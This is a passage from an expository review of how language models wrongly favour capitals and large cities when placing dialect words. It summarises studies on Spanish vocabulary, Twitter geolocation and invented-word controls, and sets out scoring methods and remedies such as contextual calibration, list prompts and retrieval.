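If the amount of text were the main cause, models should know most about the places that produce the most text. Kawasaki (2026) tested this for vocabulary in *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries*. The correct answers come from a database in which local linguists marked the words for 934 concepts as predominant or marginal in each country. For a car, people in Spain predominantly say *coche*, while those in Argentina use *auto*, *automóvil* and *coche*.

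Each prompt told a model that it came from a particular country, then either asked whether it would usually use a given word or had it pick every word it would use from a list. Kawasaki compared the ten models' scores with the amount of text from each country in a collection of Spanish, and with how far each country's vocabulary differs from Spain's.

The result depended on the format. The amount of text generally had the stronger link with scores on the yes-or-no questions, while the difference from Spain generally had the stronger link with scores on the lists. Two countries show the contrast:

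| | Amount of text | Vocabulary | Yes-or-no questions | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | Fourth largest | Among the furthest from Spain's | Among the two lowest average scores | Lowest score for every model |
| Equatorial Guinea | Smallest | Third closest to Spain's | Lowest average score | Third-highest average score |

Chile's result is hard to explain by the volume of training text alone. A better explanation would combine volume with distinctiveness, so that models fall back on a dominant variety and do worst on places whose words differ most from it. Spain had the highest score for eight models in one format and nine in the other, although Mexico has far more Spanish speakers. Equatorial Guinea's high score on the lists need not mean that models know much about it, because a model that always chose Spain's words would do fairly well there.

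The link with volume on the yes-or-no questions may arise partly because some models more readily accept any word for a country that appears often in their training text, whether or not people there use it. "Yes" was the correct answer to half of those questions, so a model that always answered "yes" would have an F1 score of 0.667. Eight of the ten models scored below that. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "yes" so rarely that its score was zero for 15 countries. Its best score was for Spain, followed by Colombia and Mexico.

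The study covers only 21 countries, so one unusual case can change the results considerably, and Kawasaki warns against reading the links as causes. Every question also named the country, so the study tests knowledge of words and not which place a model would choose. It does show that counting text is not enough to predict where models fail.

### What rebalancing the data changed

Researchers can test the cause more directly by changing the training data. Johnson, McMahon and colleagues (2017) did this in *The Effect of Population and “Structural” Biases on Social Media-based Algorithms* with two systems, neither of them a language model, for locating American Twitter users or their tweets. The text system learned where each word in its training tweets came from, then combined this information for all the words in a new tweet to pick the most likely area. The network system placed users near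 the people they exchanged messages with.

Johnson and colleagues distinguished population bias, caused by too few rural users in the data, from structural bias, caused by the system's design. They trained each system on tweets as collected, on a sample that matched the real shares of urban and rural residents, and on urban or rural data alone. The table gives the percentage of predictions that fell within 100 kilometres of the true location.

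| Training data | Text system, urban | Text system, rural | Network system, urban | Network system, rural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | 23.0% | 9.9% | 25.7% | 20.6% |
| Matched to population | 22.1% | 10.5% | 20.6% | 39.2% |
| Urban only | 27.6% | 4.9% | 27.0% | 5.0% |
| Rural only | 5.0% | 17.9% | 1.0% | 59.2% |

Matching the data to the population nearly doubled the network system's accuracy for rural users, though the system could locate only about one user in ten. The same correction hardly helped the text system. Even when trained only on rural tweets, it located rural tweets less accurately than it had located urban tweets when trained on the original data.

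Johnson and colleagues suggest several reasons. Words that people use everywhere skew predictions towards cities, because more of the tweets containing them come from there. The most urban tweets also had 25 per cent more words referring to identifiable places than the most rural ones. And many text systems are designed as if a local word covered an area of fixed size, although a school mascot's name, for example, covers a larger area in the countryside because school districts are larger there.

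The conclusion that the design was at fault slightly overstates the evidence. Matching the text system's training data to the population raised the rural share only from 9 to 15 per cent, so a small effect is not surprising. Training on rural tweets alone did raise rural accuracy, from 9.9 to 17.9 per cent. Rural tweets are also harder to locate. Millions of possible authors live within 100 kilometres of New York, so a rough guess often succeeds, while no circle of that size covers much of the rural population.

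Common words could bias language models towards cities too, since these models also learn from words that people use everywhere. But a language model can learn from a sentence that states where a word belongs, which the text system could use only as a few more words. Language models might therefore benefit more than the text system from additional text about small places, provided it contains such statements.

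Another trial by Johnson and colleagues shows why developers might not notice the problem. The text system reached its best overall accuracy, 21.0 per cent, when they replaced a quarter of the rural training data with urban data. Rural accuracy fell to 6.8 per cent, but overall accuracy still rose because most of the test tweets were urban.

### An experiment that could settle the cause

The companies behind the leading models do not publish their training text, so outside researchers cannot count how often a dialect word appears in it, or beside which place names. Researchers sometimes assume that the training text is the cause anyway. *Urban-R1* (2025) attributes GPT-4o's overly uniform estimates for different regions to training data from economically developed areas, but does not test that claim. A model that names the capital too often could have learned to do so from unbalanced text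 or in later training. It could also have learned about the dialect but be unable to use that knowledge in its answer.

Open collections such as DCLM let researchers count how often each city appears in training text, but a count alone would not prove that frequency causes the bias. Cities that appear often also tend to be larger, richer and better connected. To separate the effect of frequency from these other factors, researchers have to change the training text and keep everything else the same.

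Oji and colleagues show one way to test how training text affects a model's answers. They continued training an English model on different versions of a Persian collection and asked it factual questions in Persian. With the full collection, it answered 46.6 per cent correctly when the wrong options resembled the right one. Removing every sentence that mentioned the subject of a question shrank the collection by 8.5 per cent, and accuracy fell to 32.4 per cent. In a control version, the researchers removed almost as much text at random but kept every sentence about the subjects and answers. Accuracy was then 47.2 per cent, so the missing facts had caused the drop, not the smaller collection.

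They also found that accuracy fell only to 40.0 per cent when they removed just the sentences that contained both the subject and the answer, probably because neighbouring sentences still linked the two.

For dialect, Turkey would be a good setting because its largest city is not its capital. Researchers could train copies of one model on four versions of the same Turkish text:

- the original collection;
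- a version that reduces documents from or about Istanbul to the city's share of speakers;
- a control that removes the same amount of other text but keeps every document containing a place name or a regional word from the test;
- a version that keeps all the text about Istanbul and adds documents stating where some of the regional words belong.

They would then ask each copy where people use a set of regional words, and record the probability it gives each town and its final answer. If unbalanced text is the cause, wrong "Istanbul" answers should become rarer in the second version but not in the control. If a lack of explicit statements matters more, wrong answers should fall most in the fourth version, mainly for the words that the new documents cover. Istanbul would need to be the correct answer to some questions, because a model that had merely learned less about the city could also stop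 naming it.

Invented words would allow a more exact test. Researchers could insert a made-up word into documents from Istanbul and from one province at rates they choose, then vary the amount of text from each. If models weigh text roughly according to Bayes' rule, the probability they give Istanbul should rise gradually with its share of the text, and their most likely answer should switch from the province to Istanbul at a predictable point. Repeating the questions after training for helpfulness would show whether that training changes that point or makes the answers less varied.

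The models in Oji and colleagues' experiment had at most 572 million parameters, which keeps training affordable. Larger models may need fewer examples to learn where a word belongs, so the result would have to hold at several model sizes before anyone applied it to the systems people use.

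## How to measure a bias towards large cities

No test yet counts how often models wrongly name the capital as the home of a regional expression. A researcher with a good dialect atlas could build one by combining existing methods for identifying Arabic dialects, locating Twitter users and studying how models respond to terms that nobody uses.

### Choosing the expressions and the correct answers

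The researcher lists the places to cover and draws the same number of expressions for each from the atlas. The capital is the right answer no more often than any other place, so always guessing it scores no better than always guessing another place. The researcher can still reweight the results by population, much as Liu and colleagues scored typical cities both per city and per resident. The test should include expressions from the capital itself, because otherwise a model that never named the capital would look ideal.

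Many words in the older atlases have died out, so a recent survey is a better source for questions about present use. Some varieties no longer have a maintained dictionary. The New Zealand Dictionary Centre, for example, closed in 2012. *Wiktionary as a Crowdsourced Lexicon for English Dialects* (2026) suggests using the volunteer-written dictionary Wiktionary instead, partly because its editors record new words soon after they appear.

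An expression is often used in more than one place. Keleg and Magdy (2023), in *Arabic Dialect Identification under Scrutiny*, trained a classifier to name the country of Arabic tweets. Native speakers of seven dialects then read 490 tweets that the classifier had assigned to their dialect but the answer key had not. They judged the wording acceptable in their dialect in about two thirds of these tweets, so the classifier's answers were valid even though the key did not list them.

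An answer key with one place per expression also limits the score a perfect model can reach. If people use an expression in two places and the key lists only one, a perfect model will match the key half the time. When 40 per cent of the expressions are like this, the highest expected score is 60 + 40/2, or 80 per cent. In general, an expression used in *n* places adds only 1/*n* of a correct answer. *NADI 2024* (2024), a competition in identifying Arabic dialects, therefore required systems to name every country-level dialect in which a sentence is valid.

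In a test of big-city bias, the most damaging omission from the answer key is the capital. Large cities attract people from everywhere, so many regional words are also used there, and a key that leaves this out makes correct answers look biased. A word's absence from a city's atlas entry does not rule the city out. *Curriculum Learning and Pseudo-Labeling Improve the Generalization of Multi-Label Arabic Dialect Identification* (2026) makes the same point about training data, where a sentence from one country may be acceptable in another. The researcher should ask speakers from the capital about every expression on the list, but those speakers should not write the whole key, because people over-identify their own dialect when they label text, according to findings cited by Keleg and Magdy.

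### Asking the question

The question has to specify the level of the answer, for instance "In which town or city do people mainly use this word?" The level can change which system looks best. Mourad and colleagues re-scored a 2016 competition in locating Twitter users, including entries from two research groups, CSIRO and Fuji Xerox:

| Entry | Right city | Right country |
|---|---|---|
| CSIRO's first | 52.9% | 79.8% |
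| Fuji Xerox's second | 47.6% | 86.6% |

CSIRO's entry was better at identifying cities and worse at identifying countries. To compare such systems fairly, Mourad and colleagues converted every answer to coordinates, then used the same software to look up the city and country for each. A dialect test needs a similar rule for answers such as "the Black Sea coast", which may be correct but too broad.

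Asking the model for a place name is probably better than asking it for coordinates. In *Seeing Is Locating*, Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026) asked six decision models, which assign a probability to each option on a list instead of writing text, to rate how densely populated various locations were. For five of the models, the correlation between the ratings and the true densities was 0.34 to 0.40 when the prompt gave only coordinates, and 0.74 to 0.80 when it gave the place name. Reading coordinates is a different task from producing them, but the result suggests that models connect their knowledge of towns mainly with names.

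The prompt should allow the answer "I don't know", and the model can then be asked for a best guess in a second prompt. The first answers show how often the model would mislead a user, and the guesses show which places it tends to name when it is unsure. The two sets of answers need separate scores, because answering "I don't know" does less harm than naming the capital confidently but wrongly.

Small changes in wording can make a default answer much more or less likely. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), a Qwen model asked to "Name a word" gave "apple" a probability of 97 per cent. The probability was 21 per cent for "Say a word" and 2.4 per cent for "Pick a random word". A result from one wording may not hold for another, so researchers should test several wordings and report the range of results.

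The researcher should also ask each question many times, because a model that always says "Istanbul" and one that says it only slightly more often than "Bursa" can give the same single answer. A larger set of words is still necessary. If a model places two of a town's ten words correctly, its true hit rate for words from that town could plausibly be between 6 and 51 per cent, and asking about the same ten words twenty times barely narrows that range.

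### Scoring one example

Suppose a test has ten expressions from each of ten places, one of which is the capital. A model names the capital for all ten of the capital's expressions and for 50 of the other 90. It places 20 of the remaining 40 correctly.

The hit rate is the share of items for which the model's first answer is right. Here it is (10 + 20)/100, or 30 per cent. The model named the capital in 60 per cent of its answers, but only 10 per cent of the items belong there, so the capital's over-prediction ratio is 60/10, or 6. The model named the capital in 50 of its 70 errors, or 71 per cent. If it had spread its errors evenly over the nine wrong places for each item, it would have named the capital in only about eight of them.

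The macro-average is the mean of the ten places' hit rates. The capital's hit rate is 100 per cent and the average for the other nine places is 20/90, or 22.2 per cent, so the macro-average is (100 + 9 × 22.2)/10, or 30 per cent. It equals the overall hit rate because every place has the same number of items.

Now suppose that half the items come from the capital and the model behaves as before. It gets all of those items right and 22.2 per cent of the others, so its hit rate rises to 50 + 11.1, or about 61 per cent.

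| Score | Ten items from each place | Half the items from the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 30% | 61% |
| Macro-average | 30% | 30% |
| Over-prediction ratio of the capital | 6.0 | 1.6 |
| Share of errors that name the capital | 71% | 71% |
| Hit rate after shuffling the answers | 10% | 40% |

Although the model has learned nothing new, its hit rate has doubled and its over-prediction ratio has fallen almost to normal. The ratio falls because its maximum is lower for places that make up more of the test. A place with a tenth of the items can reach at most 10, while a place with half can reach at most 2. Ratios from tests with different mixes of places are therefore not comparable.

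The last row shows how much of the hit rate the model would keep if its answers had nothing to do with the questions. Software reassigns the model's answers to the items at random and scores them again. In the uneven test, 40 of the 61 points remain after the shuffle, so they reflect only how often the model names the capital and how often the capital is right. Wongso and colleagues used a similar correction when they measured whether errors in labelling photographs cluster in particular regions. Without the correction, a model that is wrong almost everywhere gets a high clustering score regardless of where its errors are.

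Uneven tests have misled researchers. In Mourad and colleagues' guide to evaluating Twitter geolocation, a baseline that always names the most common place got the country right 52.3 per cent of the time, while a real classifier got it right only 44.6 per cent of the time. The classifier did better on the macro-averaged F1 score, which counts every country equally, scoring 0.099 against the baseline's 0.005. At the city level, the baseline was right only 1.8 per cent of the time.

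Mourad and colleagues recommend reporting both a score that counts every item equally and one that counts every place equally, along with the single-answer baseline at coarse levels. A human score is also useful, because the three specialists in the Brazilian study agreed little with one another.

### Distance, direction and spread

A hit rate counts a guess in the next town and a guess at the far end of the country as equally wrong. Distance error distinguishes them by measuring the shortest path over the Earth's surface between the answer and the correct place. Two systems with similar median errors can have very different mean errors. In the Twitter competition, CSIRO's first entry had a median error of 21 kilometres and Fuji Xerox's first entry had 20, but their mean errors were 1,928 and 963 kilometres, because many more of CSIRO's wrong answers were very far away.

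Some researchers instead count an answer as right if it falls within 161 kilometres (100 miles). Mourad and colleagues note that neighbouring cities in a widely used list are on average only 32 to 46 miles apart, so a guess two cities away can count as right. In a dialect test, a model could name the capital for a word from a town 100 kilometres outside it and still be marked right.

Distance error can also make a default answer look better than it is. Madrid is near the middle of Spain, so a model that always answered "Madrid" would have a smaller average error than one that always answered "Barcelona", even if it were no better at recognising Spanish dialects.

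To find out whether errors lean towards the capital, the researcher can measure how much closer to it each wrong answer is than the correct place, as a percentage of the correct place's distance from the capital. If a word comes from a town 300 kilometres from the capital and the model names one 100 kilometres from it, the answer is 200 kilometres closer, which gives 200/300, or 67 per cent. Naming the capital gives 100 per cent, and naming a place further from the capital than the correct town gives a negative figure. This method detects a model that picks suburbs or nearby cities but never names the capital.

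Errors for places at the edge of a country tend to point inwards even if the model has no bias, since most other places are in that direction. A fair test therefore compares the model's errors with wrong answers drawn at random from the list of places. Shuffling the model's own answers would not give a useful baseline, because a model that always named the capital would have the same answers after the shuffle.

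Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its answers. For each place, the researcher multiplies the share *p* of answers naming it by the base-2 logarithm of 1/*p*, then adds up the results. If the model in the example divides its 40 other answers evenly among the nine smaller places, its entropy is 2.24 bits, compared with 3.32 bits if it named all ten places equally often. Raising 2 to the power 2.24 gives 4.7, so the answers are about as varied as if the model had named five places equally often.

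Entropy does not show which place dominates or whether any answer is right. A model would score zero whether it always named the same village or always named the capital. Entropy is more informative when calculated for each question separately, using repeated answers. If a model gives the answer "Istanbul" every time for one word but varies its answer for another, it may be confident about the first and guessing at the second.

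### Correlation with population

If a model favours large places in general, and not only the capital, over-prediction ratios should rise with population. Populations differ so much that researchers should use ranks or logarithms instead of raw populations. In the results of Mor-Lan and colleagues, the logarithm of population explained about three times as much of the variation between countries as raw population.

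A rank correlation with population can miss a model's default to a single city. In the ten-place example, the capital's ratio is 6 and the other nine places have the same low ratio. If the capital is also the largest place, the correlation is only 0.52, which could easily arise by chance with ten places. The correlation is better suited to cases where the second- and third-largest cities also attract wrong answers.

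In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (2024), Manvi, Khanna and colleagues introduced a score that was still in use in November 2026. They asked five models to rate 2,000 populated locations around the world from 0.0 to 9.9 on topics with a true answer, such as rainfall, and topics without one, such as the average intelligence or attractiveness of residents. On topics without a true answer, an unbiased model would give every location the same rating, rate at random or refuse.

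The bias score multiplies three quantities: the rank correlation between the ratings and some property of the locations, the average distance of the ratings from their mean, and the square of the share of questions answered. With a correlation of 0.6, an average distance of 0.5 and answers to 90 per cent of the questions, the score is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.81, or 0.24. Manvi and colleagues used infant survival as the property, as an indicator of living standards. They suggest using population density to measure a preference for urban places. In their own data, infant survival predicted the ratings better than population density did, so an apparent preference for cities may partly be a preference for rich places.

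Wongso and colleagues computed the same score for their six decision models, using the same 2,000 locations. All six rated poorer regions lower on all five topics without a true answer. For intelligence, three were more biased than Gemini Pro, the most biased model in the 2024 study.

Their results also showed a weakness of the score. GPT-6 Luna scored close to zero for intelligence because it rated almost every location about 5.0 and declined to answer 8.8 per cent of the questions. The tiny differences between its ratings still correlated with infant mortality. Because the score multiplies the correlation, the spread and the answer rate, a low value for any one of them makes the score low, so a researcher should report all three separately. This work did not test questions about where a word or a speaker comes from, so it is relevant to dialect tests only for its method.

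A correlation with population also doesn't show that population is the cause. *Characterizing Bias* (2025) examined why models preferred mainland Chinese or Taiwanese names when choosing between candidates. It tested separately whether the names' frequency among real people or online explained the choices, and for most models neither did. A dialect test should likewise record each town's population, its share of online text and whether it is a capital.

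### Asking about words that do not exist

A model's answers about real words reflect both learned information about those words and the model's default guesses. A researcher can isolate the defaults by asking where people use an invented word. Any place in the answer must then come from a default, or from a clue in the word's form or in the question.

The idea of testing a model with inputs that have no content goes back at least to Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*. They gave GPT-3 inputs such as "N/A" to see which answer it favoured without any evidence. When the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, GPT-3 labelled "N/A" positive with a probability of 62 per cent. For questions of fact, they used openings such as "N/A was born in". They also found that GPT-3 often answered "America" when the correct answer was less common.

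"N/A" is a poor choice for a dialect test because a model may treat it as a missing value rather than a word. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a similar failure. When the question and answer were both "N/A", the model judged them a match because the text was identical. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) instead uses strings of random words from the test material and averages the results over many strings.

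*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) offers the closest precedent for dialect words. Jung and Gonen cut real terms into pieces and recombined them, for example turning *enteric* and *macromolecule* into *entermolecule*. They then discarded every term that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, which left more than 62,000 invented terms and names, mostly from medicine, science and lists of events.

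For a dialect test, the researcher would invent words by combining pieces of words from all the places on the list, so that their sound does not favour any one place. Speakers from several regions should then remove any that they know or that still sound local. This check matters more for dialect than for medicine, because many dialect words seldom appear in writing and a search of documents would miss them.

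Jung and Gonen asked models whether each term existed, and also asked questions that assumed it did, such as where it was discovered. The table gives the share of invented terms for which a model answered as if the term were real.

| Model | Asked whether it exists | Asked about its place |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 8 billion parameters | 5% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning effort | 4% | 73% |
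| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 33% | 85% |

In Jung and Gonen's tests, several models seldom accepted an invented term when asked directly, but went along with it when the question assumed that it existed. "Where do people say this?" makes the same assumption. Jung and Gonen measured whether models answered but not which places they named, so their results do not show whether models prefer large cities. A dialect test would also count the places named.

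Behaviour on invented terms seems to carry over to rare real ones. Across models and question types, the rate at which models declined to answer about invented terms correlated at 0.78 with the rate for rare terms, but at only 0.31 with the rate for common ones. Most dialect words are probably rare in training text, so the control is likely to be informative about them. The researcher should run it without web search. Jung and Gonen noticed that models with search often decline to answer about invented terms because the search finds nothing, whereas a search for a rare real word may still return a few misleading pages.

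### Separating missing knowledge from bias

When a model says that a village word comes from the capital, it may not know the word, or it may know where people use it and name the capital anyway. The invented words help to estimate how many of these errors come from guessing.

In the ten-place example, the model misplaced 70 of the 90 expressions from outside the capital and named the capital for 50 of those. A model that names the capital for 70 per cent of invented words would name it for about 49 of the 70 misplaced expressions if it knew nothing about them, which is close to the 50 observed. Ignorance combined with a strong default to the capital would then explain the errors. The same default would also place about seven of the capital's ten expressions correctly, even if the model knew nothing about them.

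If the model names the capital for only 30 per cent of invented words, guessing accounts for about 21 of the 50 errors. The other 29 need another explanation. For instance, those words may have appeared in training text about the capital, or the answer key may have left out the capital even though people there use them.

A reversed question tests for knowledge more directly. The researcher names the town and asks which of five expressions people use there. If a model regularly picks the right expression but names the capital when asked where people use it, the model has some of the relevant knowledge but does not apply it. One correct choice proves little, because a random guess among five options is right 20 per cent of the time. The question format can also affect the result, as it did in the Spanish study.

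A more accurate model can still have a default answer. When Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated their questions with the country named in the prompt, the more accurate models made fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors gave the American answer. Among models that were right more than 70 per cent of the time, the correlation between accuracy and that share was 0.64. The same pattern could appear in a dialect test. If a model makes only four errors in 100 answers, its over-prediction ratio is just 1.4 even when all four errors name the capital.

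### What can distort the results

Forcing a model to choose makes ignorance look like a preference. The score in *Regional Bias in Large Language Models*, for example, shows which region a model picks when forced to, not how often it would mention that region to a user unprompted. Listing options also gives the model help that real users don't, by narrowing a whole country to a handful of places.

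If the researcher does use a list, the order of the options should change each time, and so should the order of any solved examples in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues found that, with four examples, a small version of GPT-3 repeated one of the four example answers in 50 per cent of its predictions, though this was correct only 25 per cent of the time. Answers near the end of the prompt influenced the predictions most. GPT-3 is long out of date, but an example whose answer is the capital could still create the bias the test is meant to detect.

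Place names in the text can make a model look better at dialects than it is. In *Explainability of machine learning approaches in forensic linguistics*, Roemling, Scherrer and Miletić (2024) trained classifiers to assign German-language social media posts to regions. They deleted one word at a time and measured how much the classifier's confidence fell. On average, 14 of the 100 most influential words for each region were place names or similar references, such as *Zürich* and *Österreicher* (Austrian).

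Removing place names before the test only partly solves the problem, because local beers and football clubs can also reveal a place. As a further check, the researcher can use the deletion method, which removes the regional expression from a sentence. If the model's answer stays the same, the expression probably did not determine it.

Most large tests use another language model to grade the answers, and that grader may share the bias and accept "Istanbul" for a word from Bursa. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared 80 of their grader's judgements with human ones and found 92 per cent agreement, then repeated the grading with a model from another company and got very similar results. Two models can still make the same mistake, so it is safer to have the grader copy out the place name and let ordinary software compare it with the answer key. The researcher also needs a rule for answers in which the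 model declines and then suggests a place anyway. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 answers in which models had declined, and 17 per cent of them contained false information about something related.

Finally, the model may have seen the test during training. It can legitimately learn where a word belongs from a dialect atlas, but not by memorising the test's questions and answers. Wongso and colleagues took their questions from public collections, so they ran three checks for memorised material and found little sign of it. A dialect researcher could publish only half of the expressions and compare the scores on the two halves, and could invent new words for every round of testing.

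## Ways to reduce the bias and how well they work

Users can word a question differently. Developers can correct a model's probabilities, give it access to a dictionary, or train it on more dialect text. Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from related tasks, such as listing American states or judging the quality of dialect text, so it seldom shows how much they would reduce wrong answers that name the capital.

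### Asking for a region, several places or an admission of doubt

The easiest change is to ask the model for a region instead of a town. In a related task from *GPSBench* (2026), models given coordinates named the right country in 59 to 97 per cent of cases, the right province or state in 26 to 73 per cent, and the right city in only 1 to 23 per cent. Models should also be right more often about a word's region than about its town, because there are fewer regions to choose from and most words are used across an area. But a model can also favour one region by default, as the preference for Central Indian customs showed, and a region is little help to someone who needs to know the town.

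Another option is to ask for several places, with a probability for each. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested this kind of prompt on 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each, such as "Name a US state". They collected 100 answers per question and counted how many different correct answers appeared. Each request for a list, with or without probabilities, asked for 20 answers.

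| Model | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 5% | 60% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 61% | 66% |
| o3 | 11% | 70% | 71% |

Most of the gain came from asking for a list, and the probabilities added little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports a similar comparison, in which GPT-4o covered 90 per cent of the answers when asked only for up to 50 of them, and 84 per cent when it also had to give probabilities. The probabilities still show a reader whether the model rates the capital as nearly certain or only slightly more likely than a small town.

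Zhang and colleagues trace the lack of variety in single answers to the people who rate models' replies. They examined 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had marked as equally correct, and found that the raters tended to call the more typical reply more helpful. According to their derivation, training on such ratings raises the probability of each answer to the power γ = 1 + α/β and rescales the results, where α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text and β is that of a penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier state. If α and β are equal, γ is 2, which has the same effect as the temperature of 0.5 that raised Cleveland's share from 40 to 53 per cent. The derivation assumes that the raters consider the answers equally good, which is plausible for an obscure dialect word, since few raters would know the right town.

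Asking for a list partly undoes this narrowing, but it does not correct the bias in the training text. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a list of states with probabilities, the figures closely matched how often each state appears in RedPajama, an open collection of training text. Requests for a single state kept producing California and Texas. In the imaginary country where people in the capital write 8.5 times as much as people in the region, a list that matched the text would still put the capital first, at 74 per cent, but it would also show the region, at 26 per cent.

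Developers might instead ask the same question many times and count the answers. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that this works badly. They told GPT-4o to answer "A" 70 per cent of the time and "B" 30 per cent, and it answered "A" in all 200 attempts. It gave the correct percentages when they asked it to describe the distribution, but the prompt had already stated them.

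Jang and colleagues ran a harder test with 100 questions from American opinion surveys. They measured how far GPT-4o's distribution of answers was from the real respondents', on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The distance was 0.46 when the model answered as 100 different people, one at a time, and 0.22 when it estimated the whole distribution in one reply.

Warning a model about its bias may not help. In Jang and colleagues' experiments on random choices, naming the bias in the prompt left the average error unchanged at 0.52. Forbidding the model's favourite answer produced a new favourite. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78 per cent of requests, and when told not to choose 42, it chose 37 in 52 per cent. A prompt that forbids "Istanbul" could similarly produce a run of "Ankara" or "Izmir", and it would rule out the right answer for words that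 do come from Istanbul. In the tests of audio models on recorded speech, adding solved examples to the prompt barely improved the Hindi results, and prompting for written reasoning made Gemini worse at identifying English accents.

A model's stated probabilities may also be inaccurate, even if it answers "Istanbul, 60 per cent" every time. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked open models how likely a traveller was to choose each of 300 American airports. When the researchers repeated the question, a model's top few choices soon settled. But Llama models of different sizes gave very different distributions, and switching between these models changed the answers more than changing details of the prompt did. Comparing the answer with a different model's is therefore a better check than repeating the question.

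A model can also answer "I don't know". *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether models decline questions that can't be answered as asked, for instance because a necessary fact is missing. Larger models were no better at declining, and extra training in reasoning made models worse at it even as it improved their accuracy. A carefully written system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) helped. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models often detect internally that a problem has no solution but don't say so in their answers.

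Unlike these questions, most questions about dialect have an answer, though the model may not know it. Training could still encourage a model to admit ignorance. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model trained to write "I don't know". The paper's test mixes 3,678 unanswerable questions with 4,542 answerable ones, so a model cannot do well by always declining. A dialect test needs the same kind of mixture, and its answerable questions should include some about words from small places.

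A model could avoid errors by refusing to discuss small places. In the earlier example with ten places and 100 expressions, the model gave 30 correct answers, 10 of which named the capital. If it declined every question it got wrong, it would make no errors, but a third of its remaining answers would name the capital, where only a tenth of the expressions belong. People asking about words from elsewhere would usually learn nothing. A reply that gives a likely region and the model's confidence would be more useful than a refusal.

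### Correcting the model's probabilities

A developer who can see a model's probabilities can try to remove its default mathematically. The standard method is contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in their work on GPT-3. The developer gives the model inputs without content, such as "N/A", and averages the probability of each answer across them. The developer then divides each answer's probability for the real question by that answer's average and rescales the results to add up to one.

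For dialect, invented words can serve as the inputs without content. Suppose a model gives the capital a probability of 0.70 for invented words, and towns A and B 0.15 each. For a real word from town A, it gives the capital 0.50, town A 0.30 and town B 0.20. Dividing each probability for the real word by the one for invented words gives 0.71 for the capital, 2.00 for town A and 1.33 for town B. Rescaled to add up to 1, these are about 0.18, 0.49 and 0.33, so town A becomes the most likely answer. The capital had the highest probability before the correction, but that probability was lower than for invented words, which is evidence against the capital.

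The same correction can make a right answer wrong when the word does come from the capital. Suppose the model gives the capital 0.75 for one of its own words, town A 0.17 and town B 0.08. The capital's 0.75 is only slightly higher than the 0.70 it gets for invented words, so dividing and rescaling gives the capital 0.39, town A 0.41 and town B 0.19, which puts town A narrowly first.

This is because calibration treats all places as equally likely before considering the word. *LAMPO* (2024) criticises the method for assuming an even spread of probability when the input is "N/A". In some classification tasks, "N/A" fits one label better, such as "neutral" or "non-hate". For dialect, treating all places as equally likely suits the question of where people mainly use a word. For the question of where a particular speaker comes from, the developer should account for population by multiplying each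 calibrated probability by the place's share of speakers. The table shows this calculation for a country where half the speakers live in the capital and a quarter in each of two towns.

| | Capital | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Word from town A:** original | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Calibrated | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Calibrated, then adjusted for population | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| **Word from the capital:** original | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
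| Calibrated | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Calibrated, then adjusted for population | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

The adjustment assigns both words to the correct places, but it could fail with other figures. If the model had given the capital 0.50 for one of the capital's own words, as it did for the word from town A, no correction of this kind could have distinguished the two words.

Wongso and colleagues use a similar multiplication to label photographs. They multiply the probability that a model gives each label from the image alone by a separate system's estimate of how likely that thing is to be found where the photograph was taken. With a conventional image classifier, this raised accuracy on one set of species photographs from 60.2 to 73.5 per cent, but on everyday photographs only from 50.1 to 51.2 per cent. Location is a much better guide to which species live somewhere than to what people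 photograph. For dialect, multiplying by figures from an atlas should likewise help more than multiplying by population, provided the atlas covers the word.

In the closest test of calibration, which concerned people and organisations rather than words, Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-3 on facts that included places of birth, places of death and the locations of headquarters. Calibration improved a small version's accuracy on these three kinds of question, averaged over 15 wordings. Across all kinds of fact, it raised the largest version's accuracy from 23.5 to 30.1 per cent when the prompt contained no solved examples. With one example the gain was only 0.1 percentage points, and with four or eight accuracy fell slightly. GPT-3 is far weaker than current models, so the size of these gains is a poor guide to calibration's effect on them.

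Several practical problems remain. *LAMPO* points out that many commercial models do not reveal their probabilities. The decision models that Wongso and colleagues tested, two of them commercial, do report probabilities, but someone has to choose which towns to offer them. A developer could estimate the probabilities by asking a question many times, but if a model named the capital for every invented word, the estimates for the other towns would be zero and could not be used as divisors.

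Zhao and colleagues also corrected only the first token of an answer. In El Salvador, this could lower the probability of San Miguel as well as that of the capital, San Salvador, if both names begin with the token "San". The choice of calibration input also affects accuracy. When GPT-3 sorted news articles by topic, its accuracy was 48.5 per cent without calibration, 57.3 per cent with "abc" as the input and 64.5 per cent with "N/A". According to *Batch Calibration*, a badly chosen input can add bias, so a developer should average over many invented words.

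### Looking the word up

Retrieval can help when a model has learned little about a word. Software searches a dictionary, an atlas or the web for the word and copies the matching entries into the prompt, and the model bases its answer on them. This addresses the shortage of sentences that state where a word is used, because a single dictionary entry can supply that fact.

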